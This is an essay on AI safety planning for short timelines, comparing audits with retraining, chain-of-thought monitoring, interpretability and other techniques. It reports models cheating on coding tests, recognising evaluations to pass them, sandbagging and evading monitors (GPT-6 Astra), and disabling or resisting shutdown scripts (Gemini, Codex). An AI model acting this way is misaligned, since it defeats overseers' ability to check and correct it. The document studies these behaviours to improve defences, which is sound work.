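Nothing that companies or governments have agreed to so far comes close to Plan A or B. The White House accord has no terms about speed, and the six weeks that Anthropic announced are less than Plan C's minimum of two months. The present situation is probably Plan D, with parts of Plan C at some companies.

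### A plan for a company that will wait three months

In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Hobbhahn (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, imagined a company that expects to have AI capable of replacing its top researchers by 2027. The company promises to carry out whatever safety plan he gives it, but it won't accept a delay of more than three months. Hobbhahn wanted to have the best possible plan ready for such a company.

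His assumptions are deliberately cautious. He assumes that researchers make no major breakthrough and have only improved versions of today's tools, and that there is no big treaty or law. He also assumes that the basic design of AI systems stays the same, although people may no longer be able to read the models' reasoning.

Hobbhahn then sets two minimum requirements. First, nobody should be able to steal the model's weights, and the model should not be able to copy itself out. Second, the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research, say tenfold, must not be scheming successfully. If both hold, the company can use that AI to do a century's worth of human safety research in under a year. To meet these requirements, Hobbhahn relies mostly on monitoring, control and evaluation. He gives fundamental research a lower priority because betting on it first seems too risky with only two or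 three years left.

The year in this scenario will soon pass, but planners can still use the scenario by choosing a later year and keeping the three-month limit.

Hobbhahn would like developers to accept up to twice the running cost in ordinary use to keep a model's reasoning readable, but he concedes that a company that refuses to wait longer than three months might also refuse to pay for this. A scenario should therefore state separate limits on money and time, since a company could spend more on computing without delaying a release.

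Slow projects can still make sense on a short schedule. Hobbhahn suspects that it takes years to build some of the security a company will need when AI automates its research. If so, the company has to start before the need feels urgent.

One commenter objected that the plan leaves out governments. It assumes that they won't react in time, which the commenter thought reasonable but far from certain. A plan for the same dates could concentrate on demonstrating dangerous capabilities, briefing senior officials, preparing for emergencies and working out how to verify that developers follow rules. It could also cover what the other companies should do if one pulls far ahead. The commenter cited the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a case where the US government suddenly became much more interested in a security problem.

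Events since then partly support each of them. The US government did get involved, but its voluntary accord would not have given the company in Hobbhahn's scenario more than its three months. It seems best to keep that scenario and add another in which governments secure more time.

### How hard alignment may be

Anthropic's 2023 statement describes three cases for how hard it could be to make advanced AI safe. In the optimistic case, existing techniques such as learning from human feedback are largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate case, catastrophe is a real possibility, but enough scientific and engineering work can prevent it. In the pessimistic case, people cannot control a system that is broadly more intelligent than they are, so they should not build one.

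Each case favours different work. If alignment is easy, safety research has less to add, and a planner can focus on preventing misuse. Anthropic expects its research to matter most in the intermediate case. Improving current training methods would achieve a lot at the easier end of that case, while mechanistic interpretability looks most promising at the harder end. In the pessimistic case, the most useful research would produce convincing evidence that safety techniques don't work, giving governments and companies grounds to stop development.

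Evidence about which case is true may come late. Anthropic warns that the pessimistic case might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, because weaker systems would behave well in both. Suppose, with invented figures, that a planner gives the optimistic case a probability of 30%, the intermediate case 50% and the pessimistic case 20%. A new model then passes a careful audit. If its chance of passing was 90% in the optimistic case, 80% in the intermediate one and 75% in the pessimistic one, the probability of the pessimistic case falls only from 20% to 18%. A long run of good audits would lower it further, but only if the later audits gave new information.

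Anthropic sells AI models, and it has an interest in a division of cases in which its own research matters most in the middle one. But the statement includes a case in which the company should not build its most advanced products. The advice to treat this case as possible until there is enough evidence against it goes against Anthropic's commercial interest.

### Evidence about leads

Under Plan C, a company can use only the lead it has. Press coverage of Anthropic's delay described the leading American companies as often only a few months apart. A lead of a few months is enough for the lower half of Plan C's range, if the leader is willing to use all of it. A company a few weeks ahead can't follow Plan C unless its rivals slow down too.

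The gap between American and Chinese developers matters more for Plan B, which needs a lead of one to three years. The likely size of that lead depends on when dangerous AI arrives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, considers full automation of AI research in 2027, 2035 or 2045. MacAskill put the chance that the United States beats China to human-level AI at 95%, 80% and 50% respectively. These are rough guesses about who will get there first, not measurements of today's gap, but they are a reason for caution about plans that work only through American companies, because such plans are worth less the longer AI takes.

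Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, also limit the time available. Suppose a closed model reaches a certain level of hacking skill in January and an open-weight model matches it in September. The closed developer's safeguards then keep that skill from criminals for at most eight months. This eight-month gap is the relevant one when the danger is misuse. When the danger is a model acting against its own developer, the developer's lead over its nearest closed rival matters more, because it determines how long the developer can keep testing before the rival catches up.

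Any of these gaps can mislead. Comparisons of released models miss the models that companies use only internally, and a developer that publishes its own test scores has an interest in appearing to lead. A range, such as one to six months, is safer to plan with than a single figure.

### Evidence about timing

*Broad timelines* (Ord, 2026) collects forecasts from people who disagree about when AI will transform the world. The table also includes Ord's own forecast and one Ryan Greenblatt gave in a comment on the essay.

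| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic (early 2025) | AI comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Possibly 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030, with an 80% range from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research | Full automation of AI research | 25% within two and a half years, 50% within five |
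| Toby Ord, philosopher | AI that could take over if misaligned and is doubling the rate of technological progress | Median 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |

Amodei has the clearest stake, since the prospect of very powerful AI helps his company raise money and sell its products. Hobbhahn accepts that companies have some incentive to exaggerate, but he gives their forecasts weight because they see advances before anyone else. He adds that several people who left these companies, and so have less to gain, still expect very powerful AI soon.

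The forecasts differ partly because they are about different events. AI could automate AI research years before it takes over all remote work. But Ord's main point is that each individual forecast also covers a wide range of dates. Kokotajlo has a reputation for expecting AI very soon, and his most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will have happened by then. Ord calculates that Kokotajlo's forecast implies a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A planner who used only the median would prepare for the next term and have no suitable plan for the 65% chance that it arrives at another time.

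Forecasts also change. The average forecast on Metaculus, a prediction site, fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. Someone starting a ten-year programme should expect opinion about its deadline to change several times before the programme ends.

### Whether to plan mainly for short timelines

Ord concludes that people should plan for the whole range of timelines. Greenblatt agrees that the uncertainty is wide but thinks most people should still focus on short timelines, because their work has more influence there. Fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later. The risk is probably higher if AI comes soon, so there is more of it to reduce. Safeguards are also easier to design for a world that resembles the present one. He expects work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AI takes longer, and thinks work aimed at long timelines is less often useful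 if AI comes soon.

MacAskill and Taylor accept much of this but also give reasons to plan for more time. More time allows the field to grow, train people and learn which problems matter. They also argue that preventing a takeover is worth more if the surviving world is a better one. By their estimates, the future is worth about 30% to 50% more if AI research is automated in 2035 than if it is automated in 2027. Work aimed at the 2027 case would therefore need to reduce risk by 30% to 50% more to do equal good.

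Those figures don't account for how likely each date is. If a planner thought 2035 twice as likely as 2027 (an invented ratio), the reduction in 2027 would have to be 2.6 to 3 times as large. The estimates also rest partly on a guess that Chinese dominance would be much more likely than American dominance to leave a few people in control of everything, and MacAskill and Taylor say they could have reached the opposite result on a different day.

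They think experienced researchers who can start today probably do the most good by preparing for short timelines, in which skilled people will be scarcer than money. They advise funders to focus on timelines closer to 2035, because building organisations that can spend large sums well takes time.

Ord suggests discounting a slow project by the chance that transformative AI arrives before it produces results. He thinks there is about a one in five chance of that happening within five years, so a project that takes five years keeps about 80% of its value. With Greenblatt's forecast for automated research, it would keep about half. Even that loss may be acceptable, since a person's best option is often several times better than the next best. An ambitious programme worth three times as much as the alternative would still be worth one and a half times as much after losing half its value.

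The calculation overvalues slow projects in a race because it assumes that a project finished in time gets used. By then, a company may already depend on models that the new method doesn't fit. Ord notes that the leading companies and AI technology could be different in 2035. A five-year programme tied closely to today's models could therefore be obsolete even if it finishes on schedule.

The disagreement matters less for a whole portfolio than for one person's career. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, agrees with Ord about breadth but thinks people should specialise. In Delaney's view, staff at leading developers should focus on very short timelines and school students on longer ones, even if they share the same forecast. The same division seems right between a laboratory's safety lead, who can influence the next model, and a funder, who can support a team for years.

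*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, lists two common mistakes in responding to uncertainty about timelines. One is to carry on as usual because nobody knows the answer. The other is to choose the plan that minimises regret instead of the one that does the most good. For example, a funder might pay only for quick techniques so that nobody could accuse it of being late.

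### Four scenarios for the rest of the plan

Two values on each of the three axes would give eight scenarios, which is more than most planners can use. Some lead to the same decisions, so planners can merge them.

A planner could assume a 50% chance that AI can do most AI research within five years, which matches Greenblatt's forecast. Ord's figure is lower, but it is for a more demanding event.

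Suppose that, if this happens, there is an 80% chance developers will accept less than a year of delay for safety, which covers Plans C, D and E. With so little delay, difficulty matters a great deal, because there won't be time to develop new techniques if the available ones prove inadequate. Suppose also that there is a 60% chance improved versions of current techniques would be enough.

If developers or governments do secure a year or more, researchers can spend the first months finding out how hard the problem is, so one scenario covers both levels of difficulty. One scenario is also enough if AI takes longer than five years, because researchers will have had time for slow projects whatever developers decide at the end, and nobody can predict much about how cooperative governments will be by then.

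The probabilities in the table come from multiplying these invented figures. For example, the first is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 24%.

| Scenario | Time until AI can do most AI research | Delay that developers accept for safety | Difficulty of alignment | Closest plans | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close race, manageable problem | Under five years | Under a year; plan for three months | Improved current techniques are enough | C, D or E | 24% |
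| Close race, hard problem | Under five years | Under a year; plan for three months | Improved current techniques are not enough | C, D or E | 16% |
| Bought time | Under five years | A year or more | Either | A or B | 10% |
| Long wait | Five years or more | Unknown | Either | Any | 50% |

The result depends most on the estimate of time. If the chance of automated AI research within five years is 20% instead of 50%, the combined probability of the two close races falls from 40% to 16%, and the probability of the long wait rises to 80%. A planner should try both estimates and be more confident in projects that look worthwhile under each.

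## Listing what quick techniques and ambitious programmes can deliver

In the two close-race scenarios, a developer may have only three months to make a dangerous model safer. For each candidate technique, a planner needs to know how it works, what it requires, when a developer could use it and what result would show that it had failed. Writing down the failure test before the work starts helps, because a team that has already spent two years on a method can usually find a reason to continue.

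### Google DeepMind's preference for short notice

In its 2025 plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind weighed approaches that might give general theoretical guarantees but might not be ready in time against improvised ones that had "rough edges" but would be ready sooner. It concentrated on techniques that fit easily into how developers already train and run models. DeepMind calls its approach "anytime" because it could put the mitigations in place quickly if it had to.

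DeepMind thought powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, and that AI systems doing research might then speed up progress. It also assumed that capabilities rise fairly smoothly as developers put in more computing power and research effort. If they do, researchers can test a technique on each new model and repair it before the next one, so the technique doesn't have to withstand an arbitrarily capable system from the start. In *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, Albanie, who worked mostly on these assumptions, told the podcast host Filan that the company still keeps some variety in its portfolio because timelines are uncertain. He accepted that some of the options would make little sense if progress were very fast.

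AI progress can be smooth relative to research effort and still be abrupt in calendar time. If AI systems made research ten times as fast (an invented figure), a year's progress would take about five weeks, and a six-week audit would finish after the next generation had arrived. Quick techniques therefore have to be fast both to start and to repeat for each new generation.

### Audits that send a model back for retraining

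In Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, the researcher Sam Bowman compares early alignment work to a child's first game of bowling, in which bumpers along the gutters keep a badly aimed ball heading for the pins. He doubts that researchers will soon understand alignment well enough to get it right first time. But he thinks they can catch a misaligned model and correct it, at least while models are roughly as capable as human experts. His loop has seven steps:

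1. Developers start with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but not to act as an assistant.
2. They fine-tune it to be helpful, honest and harmless, using human ratings, ratings from other models and rewards for completed tasks.
3. At several points during fine-tuning, they audit the model with many methods in parallel. They might examine its internal activity, or prompt it in ways that take it out of its usual role as an assistant.
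4. If they find a warning sign, such as a model that pretends to share its developers' aims, they look quickly for the approximate cause. They might read training logs or test copies of the model from earlier stages.
5. They rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary, change whatever seems to have caused the problem and train again.
6. They repeat the process until they see no more warning signs. If they keep failing in the same way, they change plans and explain as well as they can why alignment looks intractable.
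7. They release the model gradually, inside the company and outside it, and keep monitoring. If they see a serious warning sign, they return to step 4.

Partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 cheated on coding tasks. Anthropic reduced the cheating by adjusting the fine-tuning, but the released model still took some shortcuts.

Bowman hypothesises that the loop will probably end after a fairly small number of rounds, and that a model which gets through it is very likely to be aligned. The more rounds developers need, the less they should trust the result. Suppose, using invented figures, that each round has a 50% chance of producing an aligned model, that aligned models always pass, and that the audits miss 5% of misaligned ones. Developers then need about two rounds on average, and just under 5% of the models that pass are misaligned. If the audits are equally good but each round has only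 a 5% chance of producing an aligned model, developers need about ten rounds on average, and almost half of the models that pass are misaligned.

That calculation assumes the audits stay equally effective in every round. But developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes the same tests may select one that can evade them. Bowman thinks a company with excellent versions of all his proposed bumpers could plausibly repeat the loop thousands of times without making the tests much less reliable, but that a handful of rounds could be too many with only two or three bumpers. He suggests adding new tests late in the process if developers need many attempts.

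A company needs about half a dozen largely independent audit methods, access to the model's internals and earlier versions, and enough computing power to retrain. It also needs permission to be late, because one retraining can throw away much of an expensive run. With the tools already built, a round could probably take weeks. Developers can also schedule audits early enough to protect their own staff. According to its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI now has an alignment evaluation that can block internal use of Astra and similar models.

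Bowman would test the whole set of audits by asking researchers who know all of them to build a deliberately misaligned model. If the model passes every audit and then takes a harmful action in a staged situation, the audits are inadequate. Failure to build such a model is weaker evidence of safety, because the researchers can try only a few of the many ways a model could be misaligned. A company should also stop trusting its audits if a model misbehaves in a staged situation while tests of its internal activity find nothing wrong.

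### Monitoring written reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor can read these steps and alert a person if, say, a coding agent writes that it will switch off a test to hide a bug.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, November 2026) lists five conditions that chain-of-thought monitoring depends on. The model must need written reasoning for complex tasks. People must be able to read that reasoning, and it must reflect the computation that produced the answer. The monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and catch more of it than it would by watching the model's actions alone.

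Whether the text reflects the model's real computation is the hardest of these to check, and no single test is enough. Researchers can plant a hint that changes the model's answer and see whether the reasoning mentions it, or alter steps in the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. They can also paraphrase the text. If the model then does worse, the exact wording carried information that a reader couldn't see.

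The comparison with watching actions alone can also mislead a planner who sees only the gap between the two detection rates, because the gap can shrink when detection gets worse or when action monitoring improves. Suppose, with invented figures, that a monitor catches 60 of 100 planted sabotage attempts from the actions and 85 when it also reads the reasoning. If the figures for the next model are 62 and 65, the reasoning adds almost nothing and overall detection has dropped. If they are 83 and 85, the reasoning adds about as little, but only because action monitoring has improved.

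Monitoring became harder in 2026. OpenAI reported that Astra, which it released in September, was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. Astra scored 60.9% on a measure of how well a model can control its own written reasoning, up from 16.1% for Sol, according to system card figures reported by Forkast, a trade news site. Astra can also complete many more tasks with no written reasoning.

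Davies and Bearman found smaller changes at other developers. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models but still legible. It also reported that Argon was no better at controlling its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro once evaluators allowed for length. Anthropic reported a slight increase in Claude Mythos 5.1's control over its reasoning. Press reports linked Astra's decline to a "looped" design that lets a model do more of its reasoning internally, but OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed this.

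Most of OpenAI's worrying results come from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and it found no sign of encoded reasoning hidden in ordinary text. The company also says its monitoring would probably have caught the agents involved in the Hugging Face hacking incident, had it been running. Monitoring is therefore still a useful and quick technique. OpenAI now monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, which takes significant computing power.

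It is much less certain how long monitoring a model's reasoning will stay useful. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* points out that several OpenAI researchers had co-written a 2025 paper calling this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". OpenAI released Astra anyway, and concluded that researchers need auditing methods that go beyond reading a model's reasoning. A developer can also damage the technique by penalising a model for what it writes, since the model may learn to leave out its bad intentions and still act on them.

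The decline weakens Bowman's proposal too. He argued that a model would struggle to evade all the bumpers because it would have to keep hints out of its written reasoning and could do little more internal reasoning than the models of the time. Both obstacles are smaller for Astra. Audit plans written before September 2026 need another look, especially if several of their methods involve reading what the model writes.

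### Interpretability for immediate uses

Interpretability researchers can also solve a specific problem without explaining the whole network. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell unexpectedly to 0%. But Sonnet had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity on a prompt that suggested a test with its activity on one that suggested a real user. When they subtracted the difference from the model's activity during the tests, a method called steering, the rate rose to about 8%.

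*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team published in late 2025, treats this as a model of useful work. A simple method partly repaired a broken safety test within the time available for an audit. Another possible explanation for the 8% is that the subtracted difference contained something related to misalignment and so caused the behaviour it seemed to uncover. The DeepMind team doubts this happened, but anyone using the method has to check.

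Sonnet's result is also a reason to be cautious about other good scores. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, OpenAI's Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may well be better aligned, but *GPT-6 Astra*, a critical review on the forum LessWrong, argues that some of its apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign. A planner would want to know whether the rate of flags stays low after researchers suppress the model's awareness that it is being tested.

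Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behaviour without looking inside it. The DeepMind team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. From the model's written reasoning, the team found that what looked like resistance to human control was confusion about which instruction took priority. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even then, so confusion may not explain the behaviour in every model.

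Projects like these need access to a model, a clear question and researchers who will try the easy methods first. The DeepMind team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working. If researchers want to continue without a measurable result, the team advises them to set another time limit and to extend only once. A project has failed if a simpler method works as well, or if its method works only on the examples used to develop it. For instance, a lie detector might score perfectly by catching models that write "I should lie now" but still miss strategic deception.

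Developers can also restrict what an untrusted model may do, so that it causes less harm if every other check misses a problem.

### The dispute over full understanding

Ambitious interpretability aims to explain everything important that a network computes. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei argued that the field could succeed before models become overwhelmingly powerful. By the end of that year, two leading groups publicly disagreed about whether to keep pursuing this goal.

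The DeepMind team had given up full reverse-engineering as its main goal. Its leader, Neel Nanda, had already told Wiblin on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours that the most ambitious vision was probably dead. His team's main evidence came from sparse autoencoders, second networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as combinations of a few "features" from a very large set, in the hope that each feature matches a concept people recognise.

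The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. For the first six months it mostly tried to make the features reproduce the model's activity more accurately, and Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, admits that he didn't learn much in that time. The team learned more once it tried the method on practical tasks. It expected classifiers built from the features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Sparse autoencoders were good at finding things researchers weren't looking for, such as a hidden goal. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted, simpler methods did better, and in the Sonnet audit the features did no better than plain steering.

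Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving his personal opinion, made the opposite case in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compared current methods to finding a software bug by printing out a few values at a time. A programmer who uses a debugger often discovers several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects advanced AI to look very different from current models, and researchers who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will stop working.

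His main evidence is that explanations are getting simpler. A 2022 study used more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words, to explain one small language behaviour: working out who receives something in a sentence. Each head has 64 channels, so the explanation involved over 1,500 channels, and it still left out large parts of the network. Gao's team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. To test an explanation, the team replaces everything else in the network with its average value and checks whether the behaviour survives.

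Gao concedes that the comparison isn't quite fair, because his team trains new models that are easier to interpret, whereas the 2022 study explained an existing one. He also reports that every current method scores zero on the strictest existing tests of understanding, which he takes to mean that the field has good measures and plenty of room to improve. The next big goal he proposes is a fully interpretable GPT-1, a 2018 model that is tiny by current standards.

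Later research supports DeepMind's doubts about sparse autoencoders. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained autoencoders with versions that had important parts fixed at random. The random versions scored 0.87 on a measure of interpretability and the trained ones 0.90, so much of the apparent meaning may not come from what the autoencoder learns. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that larger autoencoders mostly fail on the same text as smaller ones, which suggests that size alone won't fix them. But neither paper tested Gao's method, so they are stronger evidence against sparse autoencoders than against the goal.

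The goal also has problems. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that a terabyte-sized model may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. A commenter on Gao's post added that answering even one question about a model correctly requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere changes the answer. This is difficult because when researchers disable one part of a network, other parts sometimes take over its job. The commenter still wanted the portfolio to include ambitious work, since it might produce new tools and last longer.

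*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by a researcher at Stanford, disputes the complaint that the field has produced nothing useful. One of its examples is the discovery of "induction heads", which let a model continue a pattern it has already seen. The discovery later helped researchers design better language models, which shows that understanding models can have practical benefits, though in this case the benefit was to performance and not safety.

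The two sides agree on more than the titles of their posts suggest. The DeepMind team wants reverse-engineering to continue as one bet among many, and would welcome a complicated method that demonstrably works. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible. They disagree about what additional researchers should work on and how long to wait for results. DeepMind looks for a signal within two weeks, while one of Gao's supporters thinks "promising" should mean that research could lead somewhere after ten years, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 critique, adds that if researchers judge every method against simple baselines, they will keep whatever beats the baselines, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model.

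A contest could settle part of the dispute. One group would give several models hidden goals. Two other teams would have the same staff time to find them, one using simple tools and the other using detailed explanations of the networks. Researchers have already run a hidden-goal exercise, but the auditors had access to training data that included obviously suspicious documents, so some successful methods amounted to a clever search of that data. A better contest would withhold those documents and repeat the test on the next generation of models without letting either team redesign its tools.

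Suppose, as an invented example, that simple tools found eight of ten hidden goals this year and three of ten next year, while detailed explanations found four both times. A planner releasing one model this year would be right to choose the simple tools, and Gao would still be right that understanding lasts longer. If the detailed explanations found fewer hidden goals than the simple tools in both years, the case for moving people away from them would be much stronger. Ambitious interpretability would also be failing by its own standards if, after several more years, it still scored zero on the strictest tests for all models except small, specially built ones.

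### Mathematical guarantees

A guarantee is a proof that a system has some property in every case the proof covers. To get one for an AI agent, researchers would need a precise definition of the harm to avoid, a mathematical description of how the agent's actions affect the world, and a way to check that the agent can't cause the harm if the world behaves as described. A proof could cover every situation the agent may meet, while testing can only sample them.

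The description of the world is the weak point. Suppose, with invented figures, that a proof limits the chance of disaster to one in a million a year, but a planner thinks there is a 5% chance that the description omits something important, such as the agent's ability to persuade people. If disaster would then be 10% likely each year, the real risk is about 0.5% a year, or 5,000 times the proven limit. Most of the remaining work would be checking the assumptions.

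Guarantees for parts of a system are easier to prove than guarantees for the whole. Engineers can prove that the software around a model never lets it write outside one folder, without understanding the model. Such a proof might be ready in months and would help even if the larger programme failed. A proof that a general AI agent won't cause serious harm looks years away, and nobody has a reliable date for it. Researchers should count the programme as failing if its proofs cover only systems too limited to be useful, or if a system with a valid proof causes the harm the proof was meant to rule out.

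### A theory of how goals form

Training can reward two different goals equally. If a coding agent earns a reward whenever its program passes the tests, it might learn to write working software or to make tests pass by any means. As long as only working software passes, developers can't tell from the agent's behaviour which goal it has learned. A theory of how goals form would let them predict which goal a given kind of training tends to produce.

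Researchers have only fragments of an ambitious solution. Gao mentions singular learning theory, which studies why training settles on some solutions and not others, as a possible explanation of how models behave in new situations. Bowman expects that when the first human-level systems arrive, researchers' understanding of alignment will look more like today's machine-learning engineering than like aerospace engineering. DeepMind's 2025 plan leaves the study of how a system's goals change over time to future research.

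A theory would make audit results more trustworthy even if the audits didn't improve. In the audit example, a model that passed was much more likely to be aligned when training succeeded more often. So theorists who helped developers choose better training methods could greatly reduce the number of misaligned models that pass.

This work needs mathematicians, many small training runs and probably several years. To test the theory, theorists could record their predictions of which of two goals each of 20 new models will learn, before anyone trains the models. If the predictions were no better than guesses, or were right for small models but not larger ones, developers couldn't rely on the theory.

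### Whether partial techniques miss the hard part

The hard part of alignment is making a system trustworthy when it is more capable than the people checking it, can tell a test from a real opportunity, and may do irreversible harm the first time it fails. Critics of partial techniques argue that better audits and monitors don't bring anyone closer to solving this. With all these methods, developers look for a sign of misbehaviour and change the model until the sign goes away. In a weak model, that usually means they have fixed the problem, but a much more capable model could learn to hide it. One commenter on Gao's post describes the worst case as a model that encrypts its thoughts and passes every evaluation until it is too late.

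Another version of the criticism concerns the researchers. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* complains that large parts of the field are "not even aspiring" to solve misalignment. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, and a rule against pursuing ideas without a clear use might have stopped them. If researchers spend whole careers on modest improvements, the next generation may not learn what a real solution would look like. The commenter later clarified that they were mainly criticising other kinds of safety work, which they considered less principled than pragmatic interpretability.

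Bowman accepts much of this. He expects that once systems reason far better than people, current training methods will become less reliable and models will get past the bumpers in ways no human tester would have thought of. He replies that bumpers only have to work for the first systems at about human level, which could then help with the harder research. In a race, that help may also keep safety work from falling so far behind the models that an ambitious programme comes too late.

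Partial techniques also produce information. Before 2025, researchers had seen almost no models that behave differently in tests, so they could only theorise about them. With Sonnet 4.5, they had a real case to study. If developers run Bowman's loop and keep failing in the same way, they can show governments and rivals that failure as evidence of danger. Other commenters replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that such work could greatly reduce the risk even if nothing ever "solves" alignment.

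Both replies have limits. Extra time helps with the hard part only if somebody uses it for that, and a company under pressure may use it to build the next model. Partial techniques also give less warning as models improve. Anthropic's researchers noticed a problem because Sonnet's rate of misbehaviour fell suddenly to zero. A more capable model might have kept its rate at a believable 3%, and nobody would have looked. So researchers will probably learn the most from partial techniques over the next few generations of models. The criticism is a good reason to fund ambitious work alongside them, but a company that releases a model in three months will still need the audits.

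### The candidates

The times to readiness below are rough judgements for a well-equipped developer, not measurements.

| Candidate | What it could deliver | What it needs | Time to readiness | Result that would show failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits with retraining | A model of about human level that developers have checked and corrected | Several independent tests, access to internals, compute for retraining, permission to delay | Weeks per round once the tools exist | A deliberately misaligned model passes every test, or each retraining fails in the same way |
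| Monitoring of written reasoning | Early warning of harmful plans | Readable and honest reasoning, a capable monitor, compute | Weeks to months; OpenAI already uses it | The monitor misses planted sabotage, or does no better than one that sees only actions |
| Interpretability for immediate uses | Repairs to broken tests and explanations of odd behaviour | Model access and a specific question | Weeks to months, with a first check after two weeks | A simpler method works as well, or the result doesn't hold on new cases |
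| Full understanding of a network | Safety checks that keep working on new kinds of AI | Better methods, small models to practise on, long funding | Perhaps ten years, unless AI speeds it up | Methods still score zero on strict tests of ordinary models |
| Mathematical guarantees | Proof that a system avoids a defined harm | A definition of harm, an accurate description of the world, proofs that work for large systems | Months for surrounding software, years for a general agent | Proofs cover only systems too limited to use, or a system with a valid proof causes the harm |
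| Theory of how goals form | Training methods that more often produce the intended goals | Mathematicians and many controlled training runs | Several years, with no reliable estimate | Predictions made before training do no better than guesses |

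## Ranking partial solutions

A team with three months can't try every candidate, and the candidates differ in too many ways to compare at a glance.

A planner can judge each project on seven criteria:

- the share of risk it removes
- whether it will be ready in time
- its safety tax
- whether a hurried developer or a rival would adopt it
- whether it will still work on stronger models
- whether anyone would notice if it failed
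- whether a half-success could be worse than none

A project can do well on six of these and still be worthless because of the seventh, so it helps to judge each separately before combining them.

### How much risk a technique removes

The share of risk removed is the fraction by which a technique would reduce the total chance of serious harm if developers used it. A technique that completely prevents a rare failure may remove less risk than one that only partly prevents a common failure.

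A planner can estimate in steps the share of total risk that a partial solution removes, but can't measure it directly because the worst harms haven't happened. Suppose, with invented figures, that sabotage by coding agents makes up 20% of the total risk, that a monitor catches 80% of planted sabotage, and that staff stop the agent after half of the alarms. The monitor then removes 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 8%, of the total risk.

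The 80% is the only figure that comes from a test, and the one the monitor's developers are most likely to publicise. It will be too high if real sabotage is harder to spot than the planted kind. The share of risk removed also depends on what a company already does. The same monitor might remove 8% of the risk at a company with no monitoring and 1% at one with a similar monitor.

### Whether it arrives in time and anyone uses it

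Readiness in time is the probability that a developer can use the technique before the deadline, which is usually the day the developer's own staff start relying on the model. An expected date is less useful because it leaves out how much project times vary. A team that expects to need ten weeks and has twelve will still often be late if its similar projects have taken between eight and twenty. The best evidence is how long such projects took to reach routine use, which is usually much longer than the time to a working prototype.

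Past projects are a poor guide to how long a new one will take when the work changes. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post by a researcher who worked on OpenAI's early assistants, reports that the team took about nine months to turn GPT-3 into a model that followed instructions. Later, the team could produce a fairly good model in three months by reusing code and data. But according to the post, more capable models will eventually need different techniques, so a future project could take longer again.

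Adoption is the probability that developers will use a technique once it is ready. A planner needs one estimate for a developer in a hurry and another for its rivals. Promises from the developer's managers are weak evidence, especially if they made them when no rival was about to release anything. The safeguards the developer kept the last time it rushed are better evidence. The planner can also rehearse by asking the engineers to run the technique on the current model within a week and recording what other work they had to drop. For a rival, the evidence is whether it has adopted similarly demanding techniques and whether it could run this one without help.

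Adoption figures can overstate how much a safeguard helps. A company may install a monitor but assign nobody to read its alerts. Customers may also leave because of a safeguard, in which case it protects fewer people than its adoption by the developer suggests. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had, and these competitors became more widely used. According to the post on alignment taxes, the products differed in other ways, so the safeguards may not have been the reason.

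### What the safety tax costs

The same post divides the tax into lost performance, development costs and delay. A planner should estimate them separately, because one company may have plenty of money but no time, and another the reverse.

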